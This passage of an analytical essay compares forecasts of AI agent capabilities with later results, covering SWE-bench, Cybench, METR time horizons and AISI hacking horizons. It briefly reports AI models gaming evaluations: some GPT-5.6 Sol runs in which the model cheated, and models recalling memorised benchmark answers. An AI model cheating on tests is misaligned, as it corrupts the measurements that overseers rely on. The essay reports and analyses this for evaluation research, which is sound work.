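Much of the change probably comes from reasoning models. In early 2025, a good harness supplied the planning, checking and retrying that a model didn't do by itself. Opus 4.5 ran in the minimal loop on a high reasoning setting, so it could do more of this work itself. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to earlier kinds of model and warned that reasoning might make progress faster than they forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Apollo Research's summary of the work, adds that some of them thought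 the estimates too conservative.

The gap has not closed everywhere. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares a plain command-line harness with Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with the plain harness and 54.7% with Codex, while its smallest version scored 37.4% and 52.1%. A forecast for simple elicitation therefore depends on how much of the harness's work the next model will have learned to do itself. Neither the model's release date nor its Elo rating measures this.

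Either of the two formulas could have caused the errors. Elo may have risen faster than the straight line, or newer agents may have been better at long tasks than older agents with the same Elo. A forecaster could check by putting the actual ratings of late-2025 models into the second formula. If the result for Cybench were about 82%, the straight line would be the source of the error. This check is imperfect because an Elo rating is only meaningful relative to the other models in the pool, and the pool changes.

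### The forecast dates

Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when agents would pass certain thresholds.

| Threshold | Elicitation | Central forecast | 95% interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | Strong | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | Simple | January 2028 | – | By September 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | Strong | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | February to April 2026 |
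| Expert level on RE-Bench | Simple | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | By the end of 2025, on five of seven problems |

The first forecast date looks very accurate. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an anonymous list of scores, Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April 2026, while no other model on the list scored above 85%. The forecast for simple elicitation was at least 16 months too late. As of 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with the same minimal agent that SWE-bench uses.

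The Cybench date is harder to determine. Anthropic runs only 35 of the 40 tasks that Zhang and colleagues collected. According to a third-party summary of its results, the single-attempt success rate on those tasks was 89% for Opus 4.5 and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If that is right, agents passed 90% in February 2026, before the interval began. But AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 reached about 100% only with 30 attempts, and that Mythos Preview was the first to do so in one. In that case, the date may be April, at the edge of the interval. The five missing tasks make little difference, because a model that solves all 35 needs just one more to reach 90% of the full set.

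The intervals left much more room for delay than for early success. The Cybench interval extended from 8 months before the central date to 28 months after it. The early RE-Bench result fell inside its interval, but that interval covered almost eight years and would have included nearly any result.

### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

The best of these forecasts concerns a benchmark that turned out to have serious faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs and found significant flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that the task description doesn't mention. In one case, the tests import a function by a specific name, so a correct solution fails if it uses a different name. Other tests check for features that the task description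 doesn't ask for.

The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If agents could never pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The S-curve's forecast of 87% for January 2026, which was based on an assumed ceiling of 100%, would then have been unreachable. The agents' actual score of 80.9% would mean they had solved nearly all the sound tasks.

Agents do pass some of the flawed tasks, however. A score of 93.9% means about 470 solved tasks, and at least 50 of those must be on OpenAI's list of flawed ones. The agents could have guessed what the tests required, or memorized the answers, since the tasks come from public code. The auditors may also have judged some tasks too harshly. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31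 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a required parameter that the description left out, apparently recalled from the project's release notes.

Faulty tests lower the score and remembered answers raise it, both by unknown amounts. Epoch AI doubted that bad tasks explain why scores stopped near 80% in 2025, because it had estimated an error rate of only 5–10% and the models it tested had together solved 87% of the tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". According to the page, a better harness, environment and token limits also raised scores significantly in February 2026, just before the forecast date for 90%. Forecast errors of 6 points in January and one month in the spring are too small to mean much on such a test.

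Other forecasters overestimated scores on the same benchmark. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Forecasts that extrapolate a steep rise are likely to overshoot when a benchmark's last unsolved tasks are faulty, whatever general score they use.

### A newer general score

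Elo ratings measure people's preferences between answers, which may have little to do with finishing a long task. A component score built from benchmarks stops rising once models reach the top of all its tests. Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025 to address this second problem. The *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes the index as a single score based on at least four benchmarks per model, drawn from more than three dozen. Scores can therefore be compared between models that took different tests, and the index can keep rising as harder benchmarks replace old ones.

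Epoch AI says the index predicts benchmark performance well. To use it as a leading indicator for agents, a forecaster would still need to settle on an S-curve for the target benchmark before seeing the next model's results. The index might be a better input to that curve than Elo, but it would not correct for faulty tasks or a change in elicitation.

### Why one task is harder to forecast than an average

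Pimpale and colleagues cite Owen (2024), who used training compute to model performance on BIG-Bench. Owen found that the average over many tasks was predictable, but results on individual tasks were not.

Averaging can produce this result even when every task changes abruptly. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and an agent always fails a task until its general score passes that task's threshold, then always succeeds. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average success rate rises linearly with the general score. A forecaster who expects a general score of 60 can correctly predict that the agent will finish 60 tasks. But if the forecaster doesn't know a particular task's threshold, the best forecast for that task is a 60% chance of success, even though the true rate is either 0% or 100%.

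Averaging also reduces independent errors. If a forecast is typically off by 30 points on each task, and the errors are unrelated, it will typically be off by about 5 points on the average of 40 tasks and 1.3 points on the average of 500. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the tasks share. The arrival of reasoning models probably caused such an error, since these models would have done better on many Cybench tasks at once.

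Someone worried about a single dangerous task gets neither benefit. The task may depend on an unusual skill that the general score barely measures, and its threshold may be anywhere. If every agent so far has failed, the results don't show where on the S-curve the task lies, so the forecaster can only set an upper limit on the success rate. If an agent fails all of 50 runs, its true success rate is probably below about 6%. Suppose the general score adds 1.5 per generation to the sum in the S-curve, as in the earlier example. The next generation would succeed at most about 22% of the time, and the one after that at most about 55%. The lower limit is zero in both cases, and the upper limits depend on guessing the slope correctly for a task that nobody has seen an agent finish.

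### Estimating the difficulty of each task

One way to narrow that range is to estimate a task's difficulty from its content. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, do this for programming tasks, using a method that examiners developed for tests such as the American SAT. Their formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(model ability + harness ability − task difficulty)).

They first estimate the abilities and difficulties from public records of which agents solved which tasks. They then train a simple linear model to predict a task's difficulty from its description, the reference solution, the tests and the surrounding code. A language model helps by rating each task on features such as how much specialist knowledge it requires.

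Accuracy here is how often the formula gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The baseline predictions in the table use only average success rates. The upper limit comes from fitting the formula to all the results, including those it is supposed to predict.

| What was new | Benchmark | Baseline | Best version of the method | Upper limit |
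|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Pairing of model and harness | SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO (speeding up software) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The method works best when it already has separate results for the model and the harness and predicts how they perform together. It does worst on a benchmark that no agent has tried, which is the case most like a new dangerous task. The researchers call its estimates there a coarse first guess. A small error in estimated difficulty can greatly change the predicted chance of success. If an agent's total ability is 2 and the task's difficulty is 4, the formula gives a 12% chance, but a difficulty of 2 would make it 50% and a difficulty of 6 would make it 2%. The method also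 benefits from seeing a reference solution, which may not exist for a task that nobody has completed.

Ge and colleagues' method cannot predict results for a model that is missing from their data, so it cannot forecast the next release by itself. A forecaster could combine it with a general capability score by extending the trend in model ability to a future date and subtracting the task's predicted difficulty. Nobody has yet published a test of this combination on agents. The combination would also need a scale on which the difficulty of very different tasks is comparable. Ge and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2026), who found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task.

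## Task length: METR's time horizon as a forecast

If the difficulty of a task rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs for it, an agent's ability can be summarised by the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls this the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and extrapolated its trend several years ahead. Results from later models have since provided a test of that trend.

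### From pass or fail to a length

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the harder ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes 8 hours, and the longest takes 30 hours. METR timed experienced professionals on most of the tasks and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. The researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

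Agents attempted each task about eight times. METR scored every run as a success or a failure, even where a graded score was available, by setting a cutoff at the human level. The horizon therefore contains no partial credit. Its smoothness comes from combining many tasks of different lengths. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%, and in the original data it was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

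An agent's time horizon can grow while it still fails every 20-hour task, because the estimate also uses its results on shorter tasks, such as those that take one or five hours. The curve also gives a success rate for tasks of any length, whereas most partial-credit scores have no stated mapping to a success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult tasks are for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

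### Predicting success on a longer task

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. These are two points on the model's curve, and the first horizon is 10.7 times as long as the second. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so 10.7^β must equal 4. This makes β about 0.58, which together with the 50% horizon determines the rest of the curve.

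| Task length | Multiple of the 50% horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 0.09 | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 | 50% |
| 14 hours | 3 | 34% |
| 24 hours | 5 | 28% |
| 48 hours | 10 | 21% |

This curve is unusually flat. If the 80% horizon were a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the usual ratio, β would be 0.86 and the success rate at ten times the 50% horizon would be 12%.

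These predictions are averages over many tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast of 34% for 14-hour tasks may therefore mean that the agent can reliably do some of them and can't do most of the others. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours and a β of 0.86, which predicts that it would complete 39% of 20-hour tasks, yet it failed all ten runs at AISI's 20-hour network attack.

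Average success rates also change slowly. With β at 0.86, the horizon has to double about 7.4 times to raise the average success rate at a given task length from 10% to 90%. That takes about four years if the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about 1.8 years if it doubles every 89 days, METR's January 2026 estimate of the rate since 2024. If an agent goes from never finishing a task to nearly always finishing it within two releases, that task's success curve must be much steeper than the average, and the horizon can't be used to locate that curve.

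### The trend against later models

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They extended the line to a horizon of 167 hours, a month of human work, and put the central estimate in mid-2029. They noted that growth since 2024 seemed faster, which could move the date up to 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in a trend based on seven frontier models.

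No model has yet been measured at 167 hours, but the trend can be tested at shorter lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes. Reaching 12 hours from there takes log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 doublings, or 742 days at the central rate, which gives March 2027. That date is an extrapolation, not a forecast METR published. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes, so the trend was about 13 months too slow.

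| Assumed doubling time | Date for 12 hours | Date for 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 240 days (slow end of the interval) | July 2027 | August 2028 |
| 207 days (central estimate) | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 166 days (fast end of the interval) | October 2026 | July 2027 |
| 143 days (2024 models only) | July 2026 | March 2027 |
| Observed | February 2026 | September 2026 |

The last entry comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information, the update found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the central trend predicted this about 18 months too late.

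The trend underestimated the rate of growth, but it correctly predicted that growth would be large and continue, so it still did better than assuming no change. For February 2026, it implied a horizon of about 3.2 hours, which was too low by a factor of 3.8. An unchanged horizon of one hour would have been too low by a factor of 12.

Measurement error could partly explain why the forecast was too low. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even at 5.3 hours, the model would have been about five months ahead of the trend. That lead would vanish if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon were also at the top of its interval, 106 minutes. But errors that large in opposite directions are unlikely. Kwa and colleagues found that errors tend to move all the models' horizons in the same direction, because they come largely from the choice of tasks.

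In January 2026, METR moved to a new suite of 228 tasks, which raised the number lasting 8 hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the trend since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the trends from the two suites don't measure quite the same thing.

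The change of task suite has little effect on the 13-month error. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of 5.2 on the old suite and 5.3 on the new one, a difference of about ten days at the central rate. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, after it had published the 60-minute figure and before the 12-hour figure took its present form. The November update again used longer tasks, so the 40-hour comparison is the less exact of the two.

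### Forecasts that people wrote down

Forecasters who knew about the faster growth still tended to predict time horizons that were too short. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predictions she published on 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. If a working week is 40 hours, the November result is at her 80th percentile, with over a month of the year left.

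Another early-2026 forecast, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January, but the tasks differ and the periods may too, so it is too early to call this the predicted slowdown.

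Researchers have also used time horizons to forecast performance on questions that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 and gave a median prediction that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* later put Astra's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Astra therefore passed the first threshold more than a year early and may have passed the second several years early, though it was close to the limit of what that set of tasks can measure.

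### Hacking horizons

AISI uses a similar measure for cybersecurity, with an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The tasks test separate skills, such as finding a weakness in a web application. Experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on expert time estimates for the rest. At that success rate and token limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

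In November 2025, AISI estimated that the hacking horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold per year. By February 2026, it had revised the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

Extrapolating six months from Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes gives 27 minutes on the slower trend and 39 on the faster one. Both forecasts were far too low. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5, passed all six of AISI's tasks lasting 8 hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 passed five of the six on every attempt under the token limit, and passed the sixth when AISI removed the limit.

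AISI had checked whether the February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out each in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that the past models followed a fairly precise trend. But the check can't account for a change in the rate, and the rate seems to have changed twice within six months. AISI left open whether the two new models belonged to a faster trend or were an isolated break from the old one.

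The token limit makes models comparable and keeps success rates low enough for AISI to calculate a horizon. A forecast of the capped horizon therefore applies to agents working under a limit that an attacker need not accept.

AISI also analysed METR's software results and found that, excluding Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Two different sets of tasks thus gave similar rates, but the rates are not wholly independent evidence because both come from mostly the same models.

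### From steps to hours

The product formula implies that an agent can finish longer tasks as its error rate per step steadily falls. On this basis, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) argues that small gains in accuracy on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

One experiment tested execution over many steps separately from planning and knowledge. The model got a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, it was given some of those words and had to add their numbers to a running total, which required no plan of its own and no outside facts. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

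However, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and the longer text was only part of the reason. The model made more mistakes when the researchers placed more wrong answers in its history. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

This effect can badly distort a forecast from average step accuracy. For example, an agent might attempt a 100-step task on which any error means failure, getting 99% of steps right until its first mistake and 90% after it. It would succeed on 37% of its runs, because success depends only on its accuracy before the first mistake. But its average accuracy across all steps would be 95.7%, and putting that into the product formula gives a success rate of 1.2%. On a task where the agent can repair mistakes, its accuracy after a mistake also affects its success rate, because it is more likely to make another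 mistake before it has fixed the first.

METR's time horizon appears to depend partly on how well a model recovers from errors. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 had repeated an action that had already failed, compared with 2 for o1. But o1 had given up too early in 16 runs, twice as many as GPT-4. Fewer errors on first attempts are therefore only one reason horizons have grown.

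### Ord's constant failure rate

Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed a simpler curve for METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent may have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then falls by half with every additional horizon of length:

P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

This is the product formula with very short steps. It has only one adjustable number, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. Under this formula, the 80% horizon must be about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, but METR measured a fourth to a sixth.

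The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 10-hour horizon, taking β as 0.86 for the logistic.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 12 seconds |

At a 99% success rate, Ord's model allows tasks three times as long as the logistic does. For Opus 4.5, whose curve is flatter, it allows tasks 37 times as long. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal to someone who needs an agent to be almost always right, and METR can't yet settle which is correct. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. If 2% of those tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could reach 99%.

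For long tasks the order reverses, and Ord's constant failure rate predicts less success than METR's logistic curve. The predictions for a 40-hour task are 6% and 23%. Ten attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success under Ord's model and a 93% chance under METR's. A first success on a very long task would therefore be much more surprising under Ord's model.

Both could be partly right. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each group. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 4.5, which is in the middle of METR's range. Mixing easy and hard tasks makes the overall success rate fall more gradually with task length, and GPT-5's results on tasks of similar length suggest that real tasks are mixed in this way. A forecast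 for a particular task would then need that task's own half-life, which the overall horizon doesn't give.

### Too few long tasks

METR can measure an agent's time horizon well only if the agent fails a good share of the longer tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, which made it hard to put an upper limit on its ability. David Rein of METR wrote of the Opus 4.6 estimate, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated only weeks after its release. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

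The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at 8 hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. Witkin objects more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that the human times rest on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

The doubling time is distorted if the error in the time estimates depends on task length, but not if every estimate is wrong by the same factor. Suppose the estimates are right for long tasks but only a third of the true values for short ones. An agent whose time horizon grows from 15 minutes to 4 hours (four doublings) will seem to have grown from 5 minutes to 4 hours (5.6 doublings), and a true doubling time of 200 days will look like 143. Kwa and colleagues suspected an error of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, where the horizon calculated from annotators' estimates doubled about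 every 70 days. The annotators seemed to underestimate how long tasks take, particularly the easiest ones.

The horizon also depends on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, over 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours under another scoring method. The estimates differ so much because the curve of success rate against task length is flat. With β at 0.86, agents with horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours pass 50%, 83% and 94% of 11.3-hour tasks, respectively. Scoring a minority of runs differently can therefore change the horizon by a factor of 24. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that equals about 16 months of progress, more than the 13 months by which the 2025 trend missed Opus 4.6.

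METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on passing or failing. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. In the first trial, six models had up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. People paid by the hour would need roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. Opus 4.8 managed about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The measure could not separate the two older models, so a graded measure can evidently also have a floor below which it doesn't distinguish between agents.

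### Benchmark length and real work

The tasks in METR's original suite have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both kinds. The November update added more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week on checkable tasks would not have predicted either result.

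For comparison with ordinary work, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses company records to estimate how often agents complete its researchers' tasks by themselves. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take 4 to 8 hours. Success also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 35% at launching them.

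In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such records with METR-style horizons. He calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and Google's on tasks of 9 minutes. Horizons inferred from general capability scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

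Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code. Its contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers to fix the same problems, because they had to learn the code first. A task that METR rates at 5 hours might take someone who already knows the code between 17 minutes and an hour. Dividing the 33-fold OpenAI gap by these factors leaves a gap of roughly 2 to 7 times, which messier tasks and vaguer instructions could explain.

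The slow growth may partly reflect the choice of an 80% success threshold. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, with assigned lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, because the fitted curves flatten, with β falling from 1.0 to 0.66. This calculation is rough, since each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% horizons are far below both. But it shows how agents could improve quickly on long tasks while remaining almost as unreliable as before on short ones, so a forecast of one horizon would fail for the other.
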